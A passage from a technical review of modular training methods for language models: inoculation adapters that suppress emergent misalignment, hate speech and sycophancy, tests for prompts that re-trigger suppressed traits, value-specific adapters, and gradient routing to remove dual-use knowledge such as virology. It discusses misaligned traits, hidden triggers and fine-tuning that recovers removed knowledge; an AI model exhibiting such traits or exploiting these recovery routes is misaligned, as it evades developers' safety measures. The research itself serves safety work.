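| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
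| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B base | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

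Pairing an unwanted trait with an unrelated wanted one makes the test demanding, because a method that stopped the model from learning, or from applying what it learned in new situations, would suppress both.

The team compared inoculation adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, and two other methods. One of these, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes directions linked to the unwanted trait from the residual stream during training. The other penalizes the model for departing from its original answers on neutral data.

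On average, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or preventative steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The complementary-gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as preventative steering. Concept ablation and the penalty on departures had worse trade-offs, and the penalty did worst overall.

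These averages are encouraging but uncertain. Results varied greatly between set-ups, and Riché and colleagues say the confidence intervals are too wide to establish how much better their method is than the best alternatives. The comparison may understate their method's advantage, because they chose the best of several prompts or steering vectors for each emergent-misalignment test but used the first inoculation adapter they trained. However, developers must choose one of the three versions before training the task adapter, without knowing which will work best.

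The advantage is clearest for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In the cipher test, the training answers were in French with each letter shifted by an amount that depended on its position in the word. The original model couldn't write in this cipher when asked, so an inoculation prompt didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With all three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in training. This is evidence about separating capabilities rather than values.

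The hate-speech test is closer to a test of values. The original model refused to produce hate speech, so an inoculation prompt had little effect. An adapter could still learn the trait, and all three inoculation-adapter methods suppressed it in the finished model. The sycophancy test used a base model, which followed prompts unreliably. The team first attached a temporary adapter for following instructions, so that the inoculation adapter wouldn't also learn that skill. Only the three inoculation-adapter methods suppressed sycophancy, and they did so only partly.

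### Do traits return after inoculation with an adapter?

Riché and colleagues tested directly for conditional misalignment and other suppressed traits that return. In three set-ups, they tried system prompts that reversed the meaning of the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared some of its keywords, or referred to the subject of the training data. Their measure of a prompt's effect corrects for how the original model responds to it:

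effect = (trained model with test prompt − trained model with neutral prompt) − (original model with test prompt − original model with neutral prompt)

Each term is the rate of the unwanted trait. If the trained model's rate rises from 5% to 25% under a test prompt and the original model's rises from 1% to 3%, the effect is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points. The team's main charts show uncorrected rates but include the original model for comparison.

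Models trained with an inoculation prompt showed the unwanted trait in response to all four kinds of test prompt. Riché and colleagues found no such new triggers in models trained with the basic inoculation adapter. The gated version had some weak triggers in one set-up, and the complementary-gated version had clear ones in two, though much weaker than those from prompting. The versions that kept more of the wanted trait therefore also kept more of the unwanted one.

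The team also used an automated auditor to search for triggers that people might not think of. It held 20 conversations of ten turns with each model, and the researchers tested every model on the most effective prompts found for any of them. On these prompts, models trained with the basic or gated adapter were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, and the search covered only two set-ups.

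With every method tested, the finished models could still show the unwanted trait when prompted to. Even models trained only on safe data could do so, to a lesser extent. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning in general weakens a model's refusals.

They argue that discarding the inoculation adapter should leave fewer triggers, because users can't restore it with a prompt. But the task adapter was trained while the inoculation adapter was shifting the model's activations. A prompt that happened to produce similar activations might therefore bring the trait back, as prompts similar to the inoculation prompt do after inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tested this relationship only with prompts, so it is unclear whether it applies to adapters.

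Training a model with an adapter and testing it without one can also affect the results. To check for this, Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation adapter with a random one of the same size. The results were similar to those of ordinary fine-tuning, so merely attaching and removing an adapter didn't cause the suppression. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits. Some of what the model learned may therefore have depended on that adapter being present, just as learning can come to depend on an irrelevant prompt.

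### Knowing the trait in advance

The unrelated adapters suppressed the unwanted trait significantly less than the matching ones, so developers need to know which trait they want to suppress. Tan and colleagues' placebo test showed that inoculation prompts have the same limitation. For an adapter, developers also need training examples that show the unwanted trait without the skill they want to keep.

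The examples used to train an inoculation adapter don't have to resemble the task data. In six set-ups, adapters trained on a different body of text worked about as well as adapters trained on the same questions as the task. In the four emergent-misalignment tests, adapters trained on general conversations rewritten to be misaligned reduced the misalignment learned from advice on medicine, finance and sports. A developer might therefore be able to reuse one adapter for general malice on a new dataset without knowing which examples in it are harmful. That adapter would probably protect less against a trait the developer hadn't anticipated, such as a subtle form of flattery.

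## Separate modules for different people's values

Inoculation adapters hold traits that nobody wants in the finished model. Researchers also use modules to keep several sets of values in one model, because people disagree about which answers are good. In the undergraduate thesis *Congressional AI*, Ramji (2024) proposed training one LoRA adapter on the preferences of each subpopulation and routing each request to the relevant adapters. But Ramji tested only adapters for tasks such as summarization, so the thesis gives no evidence about whether the method works for values. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) keeps separate adapters for different cultures and uses a router to choose between them. The paper reports consistent improvements over prompting and fine-tuning for five national cultures.

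### Mean collapse

Preference training usually fits one model to ratings from many people. *CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a dense model trained on conflicting preferences settles on an average that represents no group well. The paper attributes this "mean collapse" to examples from different groups pushing the same parameters in opposite directions.

Their mathematical argument treats answers as points in a space. Suppose two groups of equal size give answers that form bell curves around the centres μ₁ and μ₂. If a single bell curve has to fit both groups, its best centre is the average:

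μ = ½μ₁ + ½μ₂

If the centres are 6 units apart and each group's curve has a standard deviation of 1, answers at this midpoint are only about 2% as common as answers at either centre. The best single curve has a variance of 10, compared with 1 for each group, so it also gives a lot of probability to answers that almost nobody chooses.

The calculation is correct, but it treats a dense language model as a single bell curve, when such a model actually gives every possible answer its own probability. It could give two opposing answers about 50% each and a compromise almost nothing. It can also answer people differently if the prompt describes them. In the derivation, only CuMA's answers depend on who is asking, so the result mainly shows the value of knowing who is asking.

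Sun and colleagues looked for mean collapse in real models by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. On survey questions, dense models with a LoRA adapter had an entropy of about 1.38, compared with 1.17 for CuMA. CuMA's written answers were also less repetitive.

High entropy is weak evidence of averaging, because a model that has learned little is uncertain too. Guessing among four options gives an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). One of the LoRA models predicted only 34.3% of survey answers correctly, barely more than the 32.4% before training. A better test would check whether a dense model's answers for each group move towards the average of all the groups.

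### How CuMA chooses adapters

CuMA, short for Cultural Mixture of Adapters, freezes the original model and adds eight LoRA adapters to two of the weight matrices in every attention layer. A separate frozen model turns a description of the user, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", into a list of numbers, e. The router scores the adapters using both this list and the token's representation, h:

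s = R[h, e]

R is a matrix that training adjusts, although the version the team built uses a small two-layer network instead. The router keeps the two adapters with the highest scores and uses softmax to weight them. The output is

Wh + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh

where W is the frozen matrix, BᵢAᵢ is adapter i and gᵢ is its weight. Because the profile affects the scores, two people who ask the same question can get answers from different adapters.

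Sun and colleagues used three datasets:

- WorldValuesBench contains answers to the World Values Survey from people in 65 countries. The model has to predict which answer a person with a given profile chose.
- Community Alignment contains choices between model answers by people in five countries.
- PRISM contains conversations with models and the preferences of participants from 75 countries.

The table shows results on WorldValuesBench for two base models. Distance measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the distribution of people's answers, so lower is better. HydraLoRA is an earlier mixture of adapters whose router doesn't receive the user's profile as a separate input.

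| Method | Parameters trained | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Distance, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Distance, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 32.4% | 0.397 | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| Profile in the prompt, no training | None | 37.1% | 0.311 | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| One LoRA adapter | 0.37% | 34.3% | 0.254 | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.3% | 0.221 | 45.5% | 0.223 |
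| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 46.5% | 0.235 | 45.4% | 0.279 |
| CuMA | 4.15% | 50.5% | 0.187 | 50.6% | 0.188 |

CuMA was about 5 percentage points more accurate than full fine-tuning with both models. For the other two datasets, GPT-4o judged which of two written answers suited the user better. It chose CuMA's answers over those of the original Qwen3-8B 78.2% of the time on Community Alignment and 76.8% on PRISM, compared with 68.5% and 65.2% for full fine-tuning. GPT-4o also provided the rewards during training, so these figures partly reflect how well each model learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

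The single-adapter baseline is weak. With Llama, it predicted fewer survey answers correctly than the untrained model did with the profile in the prompt, although its probabilities were closer to the real spread of answers. Its Community Alignment prediction scores are identical for the two base models, which is probably a mistake in the paper.

### Knowing who is asking

A fair comparison would give a dense model the same information about the user. Sun and colleagues include the user's profile in the prompts, apparently for all the fine-tuned models, but only CuMA also gives it to a router. They also removed parts of the Qwen3-8B version to see which mattered.

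| Version | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 |
| All eight adapters used for every token | 48.1% | 0.227 |
| No profile in the router | 47.1% | 0.197 |
| No profile in the prompt | 44.3% | 0.306 |

Removing the profile from the prompt lowered performance by 6.4 points, compared with 3.6 for removing it from the router, so the model relies heavily on information that a dense model can also use. The version that uses all eight adapters is the closest to a matched control, because it has the same parameters and information as CuMA. CuMA uses only two adapters per token and scored 2.6 points higher, so some separation seems to help, although the team doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

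A dense model may also do better with different training. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict values from detailed demographic profiles. The trained model scored 48.6% on a test across demographic groups, compared with 45.1% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. These scores can't be compared with CuMA's, which come from a different test, but they show that a dense model can learn to adjust its answers to a profile.

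### New people, but not new countries

To test generalization, Sun and colleagues held out some combinations of attributes from training, such as age, gender and education within a country. CuMA's accuracy on these profiles was 48.1%, 2.5 points lower than when it had trained on them. HydraLoRA lost 9.1 points and the single LoRA adapter lost 7.7. The comparison didn't include full fine-tuning, the strongest of the dense methods with Qwen.

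This generalization is fairly easy because the model had already trained on other people from the same country or region. The team doesn't report holding out whole countries or survey questions. It also didn't test whether further training on one group's data changed the model's answers for other groups, which would show more directly whether the modules keep values separate.

The adapters specialize by group. On mathematics problems, different demographic groups shared 76.4% of their adapters on average, but on survey questions they shared only 18.2%. Two pairs chosen at random from eight adapters would overlap by 25% on average, so the router seems to actively separate groups when their opinions matter.

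Countries with similar cultures also tended to use similar adapters. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a map of values that the router learned by itself. But the model that encodes the profiles already places related countries and religions close together, so much of the map could have come from the router's input. The team also did not remove individual adapters to see which values disappeared. The evidence therefore shows separation between groups of people more clearly than separation between values.

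### Choosing values directly

Developers can avoid guessing a person's values from demographics by specifying the values themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *V-RoLoRA*, give the router a list of ones and zeros, v, in which each position stands for a value such as security, tradition or achievement. A one means that the answer should express that value. The router turns the list into weights for the adapters:

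g = softmax(REv + b)

E is a random matrix that stays fixed while training adjusts R and b. All the adapters contribute to every token, and their weights stay the same throughout an answer. The list can't specify that security matters more than tradition, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

Training begins with example answers and continues with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a small language model called the discriminator predicts which values each one expresses. In its simplest form, the reward is the fraction of values for which the discriminator's prediction matches the target. If the target is two values out of ten, an answer that expresses none still scores 0.8, because it correctly leaves out the other eight.

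The team tested the method on ten basic human values and separately on six moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty. The table compares V-RoLoRA with the best of seven other methods on each measure. Overall F1 counts every prediction equally, while average F1 gives rare values as much weight as common ones.

| Test | Overall F1, V-RoLoRA | Overall F1, best other | Average F1, V-RoLoRA | Average F1, best other |
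|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values, Qwen3-8B | 0.548 | 0.508 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| Values, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.334 | 0.454 |
| Moral concerns, Qwen3-8B | 0.445 | 0.467 | 0.370 | 0.434 |
| Moral concerns, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.481 | 0.436 | 0.352 | 0.414 |

V-RoLoRA had the best overall F1 in three of the four tests but never the best average F1, so it handled rare values worse. Its answers also tended towards the most common combinations of values, whatever the target was. This is also a kind of averaging, and it happened despite the separate adapters. The team attributes it to the discriminator, which saw few examples of rare combinations.

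Most of the improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning. Without it, V-RoLoRA scores the same as MOELoRA, an earlier mixture of adapters, and the other methods in the table didn't use it. Replacing the mixture with one LoRA adapter lowered overall F1 by less than 0.04 in every test. Removing the value-based router lowered it more on the test of ten values, by 0.05 to 0.07. Telling the model which values to express therefore seems to matter more than storing them in separate adapters.

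Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested combinations of values that the model hadn't trained on. V-RoLoRA's separate modules generalized worse to these combinations than methods that simply named the values in the prompt. The average overlap between the target values and those the discriminator detected was 0.327 for V-RoLoRA and 0.375 for the prompt-based methods. On moral concerns, the scores were 0.307 and 0.343.

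The discriminator helped to train the model and also graded it, so high scores could partly reflect wording that the discriminator rewards. In one example, the model supports student loans on grounds of security because they promote "economic stability" and a "harmonious society". The dataset defines security as safety, harmony and stability, so the answer may reflect reasoning from the value or just repeat its definition. Human judges preferred V-RoLoRA's answers to ordinary LoRA's by 65% to 27%, but to MOELoRA's by only 38% to 30%.

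### Experts that judge answers

Modules can also represent different preferences in a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can use the scores to train another model. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, built one from several small experts on top of a frozen language model. For prompt x and answer y, the score is

r(x, y) = Σ pₖ(x)rₖ(x, y)

where rₖ is expert k's score and pₖ is the weight the router gives it. With ordinary training, the router used all the experts almost equally and the experts behaved much alike. The team added three terms to the loss. The first rewards using few experts per prompt, the second rewards using all of them across a batch, and the third penalizes experts whose judgments are correlated.

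On questions from Reddit, the share of prompts most strongly activating an expert that belonged to its main category rose from 60.8% to 84.8%. The reward model's overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. But the categories were academic, professional, cooking and fiction, which are subjects rather than values.

On a larger and more varied dataset, the experts' labels included competition mathematics, text summarization and requests for help with something illegal. These labels describe what users ask for, not what makes one answer better than another. The router receives only the prompt, and the team had a language model label each expert by what its prompts had in common. The same group acknowledges in *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) that routing shows which prompts an expert receives but not how it evaluates the answers.

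The separated experts were nonetheless easier to adapt to new preferences. The researchers froze them and retrained only the router on 50 examples of a preference, such as a taste for humour or for scientific rigour. Average accuracy across seven preferences rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with a rise of 9.6 points to 53.5% when the same procedure was used with ordinary experts. The original training data had no labels for these preferences, so the experiment does test new weightings.

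However, most of the seven preferences concern style, and the team didn't retrain an ordinary single reward model on the same 50 examples. The lead also depends on the training data. With a different dataset, the separated experts reached 79.2%, the ordinary experts 78.7%, and an ensemble of 20 reward models 80.0%.

Adapting the reward model to creativity had a small effect on the language model trained with it. The researchers trained one language model with the adapted reward model and another with the unadapted version. A language model used as a judge rated the first model's answers better in 53% of 200 comparisons and the second's in 45.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

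### The risk of stereotyping

A router that infers values from age, religion and country treats people as typical members of their groups. A secular person from a religious country might get answers meant for a believer. Zhu and colleagues point out that national labels hide differences in values within a country. More detailed profiles help only partly, since CuMA predicts a person's survey answer only about half the time.

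Sun and colleagues reply to a narrower version of this concern. They use "stereotyping" to mean predicting a group's most common answer but missing how widely opinions vary within the group. By that standard, CuMA does better than earlier mixtures of adapters because its predictions are closer to the real spread of answers. But someone who asks for advice gets one answer, and knowing how a group's opinions vary isn't enough to tell which view that person holds.

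Their tests of written answers may even reward national stereotypes. GPT-4o judged which answer suited a user based on the user's profile. Five researchers then checked its decisions by comparing the answers with survey scores for the user's culture instead of asking people from that culture.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may be incomplete, wrong or unavailable for privacy reasons. They suggest that future systems could infer a user's demographics, but this would make mistakes harder for users to notice and correct.

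Designers also have to decide which values should stay the same for everyone. Wang, Mu and colleagues warn that adapting a reward model to one person could override general principles such as fairness and safety, or reinforce harmful habits. Sun and colleagues treat safety as a subject on which the right answer doesn't depend on the user. They found that different groups share adapters when there is one right answer, which is encouraging, but they tested this on mathematics, not on safety.

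## Gradient routing during pretraining

CuMA and V-RoLoRA add their modules to a finished model, whose shared parameters already contain whatever it learned in pretraining. Gradient routing separates the parameters during pretraining. Developers label some of the training text, and the label determines which parameters that text can change. They can then delete the part of the network that was trained on virology papers, for example. In language models, researchers have mostly used this method to remove knowledge, and they have not yet shown that it can remove a value.

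### Masking the update

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, it multiplies the gradient by a mask before the update:

θ ← θ − η m(z) ⊙ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, and m(z) holds one number for each parameter. A 1 leaves that parameter's update unchanged, and a 0 blocks it. The loss doesn't change, and the whole network can still help predict the example. In a mixture of experts, by contrast, an expert that doesn't learn from a token doesn't help predict it either.

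The original version applies the mask to the outputs of neurons rather than to parameters. It replaces a layer's output a with

m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output is therefore still a, but only the unmasked neurons pass a learning signal back.

In one test, the team trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed every prediction of the word "California" to a single position in the residual stream. After training, that position was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so labeling only "California" had determined where the model stored a broader group of related words.

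### Expand, route, ablate

To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure with three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train on all the text, but when the model learns from selected tokens in the text to be forgotten, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

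One experiment tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and aimed to make the model forget stories that mention forests or trees. Afterwards, the model's loss on those stories was 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model. Its loss on other stories also rose, from 1.59 to 1.67. Forest stories made up 21% of the training data, and that increase was negligible when they made up 5% or less.

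The knowledge was also hard to restore. When the team fine-tuned the model on forest stories, it relearned them almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. By contrast, fine-tuning on less than one batch of examples reversed the effects of RMU, an ordinary unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject.

A larger test gave weaker evidence. The team routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the routed neurons hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on virology text. After retraining on both, the loss remained 0.18 higher on virology and only 0.03 higher on general text. But the retraining used 32 steps of general text and only two virology examples, so the comparison exaggerates how selective the removal was.

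### Absorption

Labels for harmful text will always be incomplete. If developers filter out the text they have labelled, the model learns from whatever they missed. Cloud and colleagues found that routing some of the relevant text also seemed to confine what the model learned from the rest. They call their proposed explanation absorption.

Labelled forest stories first build features for forests in the new neurons. Those neurons then become active on unlabelled forest stories too. The gradient for a neuron's output weights w depends on its activity a:

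∇L(w) = a ∂L/∂h

where h is the layer's output. Under plain gradient descent, a neuron with an activity of 2 therefore gets an update ten times as large as one with an activity of 0.2. The neurons that already respond to forests learn the most from each new forest story, which makes them respond more strongly still.

The new neurons may also leave less for the rest of the network to learn. When they already make the correct word in a training example likely, that example changes the other parameters less. Inoculation prompts probably work the same way.

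Either way, the module has to be on while the network trains on unlabelled text. If it is off, the rest of the network has to learn that text without it, which is a weakness of designs such as DEMix that run one expert at a time.

The first evidence for absorption was modest. When only 60% of the forest stories were labelled, the routed model's loss after retraining on forest stories was 1.53, compared with 1.49 for a model trained without the labelled stories.

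### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more precise version called selective gradient masking. Masking neuron outputs also changes what earlier layers learn, because it cuts off part of their gradient, and it doesn't protect the matrices that write each layer's results to the residual stream. Selective gradient masking instead calculates the ordinary gradient for the whole network, then sets the entries for protected parameters to zero.

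The method sorts training text into three groups.

| Text | Parts used for prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | All | Only the removable part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as safe | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |

The model trains on safe text in its deployment configuration, without the removable part, so deleting that part later does less damage. But a harmful document wrongly labelled as safe would directly train the rest of the network, so developers have to leave doubtful documents unlabelled.

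To measure absorption, the team trained models on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove Spanish. They defined leakage as the amount of Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much Spanish as the routed model still knew, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text. In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the remaining network as much as 965,000 tokens would teach an ordinary model:

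leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With gradient routing, leakage in a 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, although a language is an easy case because a single word is usually enough to identify it.

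Shilov and colleagues also examined the gradients with no masks in place. Spanish text mainly updated the removable part and English text mainly updated the rest, as expected from absorption. But the rest of the network received updates of nearly the same size from both languages. The team suspects that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. These results give absorption some direct support but don't fully explain it.

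In a more realistic test, the team removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty, where 20% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 20% less computation.

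| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on fields close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more general text. The penalty on biology, which is meant to be high, was 99% for masking and 95% and 96% for the filters. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring fields, but lost a little general ability.

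The removal also resisted later fine-tuning. The masked model needed 350 steps of training on a mixture that was half biology to recover the biology knowledge it would otherwise have had. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, the weakly filtered one 325, and a model treated with RMU only 50. Compared with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the masked model recovered faster at first and then at the same pace, so some of the removal was probably shallow.

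Strict masking has a drawback for developers who want to switch the knowledge back on. Even with the removable part in place, the model had an 85% penalty on biology. Looser masking reduced this penalty to 30%, and the penalty was still 88% once the part was removed.

### How GRAM trains its modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which is designed to make removable knowledge useful while it is switched on. AE Studio developed it with Anthropic so that a company could use one model to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else.

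GRAM keeps the feed-forward network in each layer as a core and adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

E₁(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h)

where E₁ is the core, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core always runs. GRAM has no learned router, so labels choose the modules in training and developers choose them in deployment.

A core batch contains general text and updates the core, along with the attention layers and embeddings. An auxiliary batch contains text on one sensitive subject. The core and that subject's module both help to predict it, and the module always learns from it, but the core learns only some of the time. Three settings control the process:

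- The auxiliary factor sets how often training uses text from each sensitive subject.
- The auxiliary spread is the probability that an auxiliary batch also updates the core.
- Core robustness is the probability that a core batch switches on and trains one randomly chosen module.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary dense model trained on all the text. They fit a curve to the baseline's loss during training and use it to find S(ℓ), the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a loss of ℓ. Then

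compute ratio = S(the model's loss) / S(the baseline's final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If a model with one module switched off predicts that module's subject only as well as the baseline did at step 6,100, its compute ratio on the subject is 6,100 / 10,000 = 0.61.

The useful comparison for the ratio of 0.61 is with a model that never saw the subject, because much of the skill needed to predict a story about aliens is general English, which the model can learn from other stories. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the model has kept 61% of its knowledge. Loss also falls slowly late in training, so a low ratio can reflect a small difference in loss. If the baseline's loss fell in proportion to s^(−0.1), where s is the number of steps, a ratio of 0.61 would mean a loss only 5% higher than the baseline's.

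### Switching off story topics

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and treated the other 44 as general text. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one of the topics each.

With only the alien module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories, the same as the filtered model. On stories about deadlines, a topic GRAM was supposed to forget, it scored 0.61, and the filtered model, which never trained on that topic, scored 0.65. GRAM therefore removed the topic about as thoroughly as filtering did. It was slightly worse on general stories, scoring 0.94 to the filtered model's 0.96.

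The removed topics varied, and the averages are higher than the deadline example suggests. The table also covers three other methods. One trains a model on general text and then adds a LoRA adapter for each topic. Another fine-tunes a full copy of the model for each topic. The third, MaxEnt, is meant to make a finished model forget a topic by training it to be uncertain about that topic. The last column gives each model's score after the team fine-tuned it on a small sample of the removed topics.

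| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning reversed almost all of MaxEnt's removal, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The two methods with the lowest scores on the removed topics were also the worst at general stories, which may partly explain their apparent success at forgetting.

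The effect was visible in the model's writing. GRAM was given the opening of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound. It introduced a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

### Removing dual-use knowledge

The second experiment used knowledge that can be both helpful and harmful. Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens in each of four specialist fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the specialist ones, because a module might otherwise have learned the papers' format instead of their content.

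GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering on general text, on the fields they kept and on the fields they removed. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations, while GRAM and LoRA each used about as much computation as one run. GRAM and LoRA also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed field nearly as well as the filtered models did, but MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. An attacker with more data could recover more knowledge of the removed field, even from a filtered model.

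Developers can also turn a module down instead of switching it off. As the team raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, the model's score in that module's field rose steadily to about the baseline's level, while its score on general text stayed the same. For knowledge, GRAM's parts therefore meet the standard for modules, because removing one has a predictable and limited effect.

How a module learns seems to matter more than how it is built. In 100-million-parameter models, the team built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and, separately, replaced the adapters in the LoRA method with small feed-forward networks. Neither change affected the results much, and the difference between the two methods was larger.

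### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three fields. Scores on general text stayed close to the baseline's at every size, while scores in the removed fields fell as the models grew. Larger models also recovered less of the removed knowledge when fine-tuned on a fixed amount of text. These results held for GRAM, LoRA and filtering.

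The team suggests that small models improve at virology or nuclear physics mostly by learning general English, which removal leaves intact. Larger baselines learn more facts specific to each field, so a model without those facts falls further behind a baseline of the same size. However, Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the work that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A company worried about a fixed danger, such as practical help with a weapon, would need to measure that danger directly.

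The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which it was meant to keep. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches. They believe gradients from general text had diluted the modules' updates in the smaller models, and they had compensated by using the specialist text three or four times as often. They fixed the dilution in the largest model but kept the extra specialist text. They trained only one model of each type at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the trend at those sizes is less certain.

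### Missing labels and combined modules

GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering and LoRA when labels were missing. The team removed the labels from half of the training text for a 400-million-parameter model. The filtered model and the LoRA model's core both had to train on the unlabelled half as if it were general text. GRAM switched on every module for the unlabelled half and trained the whole network on it.

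With all the modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the sensitive fields, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods. On general text, it scored 0.96 and the filtered model scored 0.99. Absorption probably explains GRAM's low score on the sensitive fields, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly. They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss particular kinds of document, such as virology written in unusual terms. A module might not absorb text that doesn't resemble its labelled examples.

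GRAM's modules also combined better than LoRA adapters. The model's virology score was about the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas adding four LoRA adapters together lowered the scores in every field. Four modules that work in any combination give developers 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs.

The researchers don't know why GRAM's modules combine better, but it may help that the core can work well with or without a module on. In the story experiment, when modules were always off during core batches, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off and 0.87 with one on. At intermediate settings, it scored about 0.93 either way. When a module was on during every core batch, the core came to depend on one, and its score with every module off fell to 0.79.

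### What separation costs

Critics of gradient routing argue that researchers have tried modular training many times and it has never caught on, because training all of a model's parameters together lets every part benefit from all the data. If they are right, companies competing on capability would avoid modular training.

GRAM's auxiliary spread controls how much the core learns from the specialist text, so it tests this objection fairly directly. These scores come from the story experiment.

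| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the core never learns from the special topics) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 (the core always learns from them) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Sharing helps, as the critics say. It improved the model's performance on general stories and on the topics it kept, but it also left more of the removed topics in the core. Roland and colleagues recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 as a compromise.

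In experiments, that compromise reduced performance slightly, though the amount varied. GRAM's score of 0.94 on general stories means it did as well as a baseline given 6% less training. In a 200-million-parameter model with the corrected way of combining gradients, the score was 0.99. When special topics made up 20% of the stories, the score fell to about 0.88. Selective gradient masking had a similar penalty of 5% to 6% on general knowledge. These experiments don't support the claim that joint training always performs much better, but none of them used a model as large as those leading companies sell. Such a company would also have to rebuild its training software, which Roland and colleagues list as a reason developers might not adopt GRAM.

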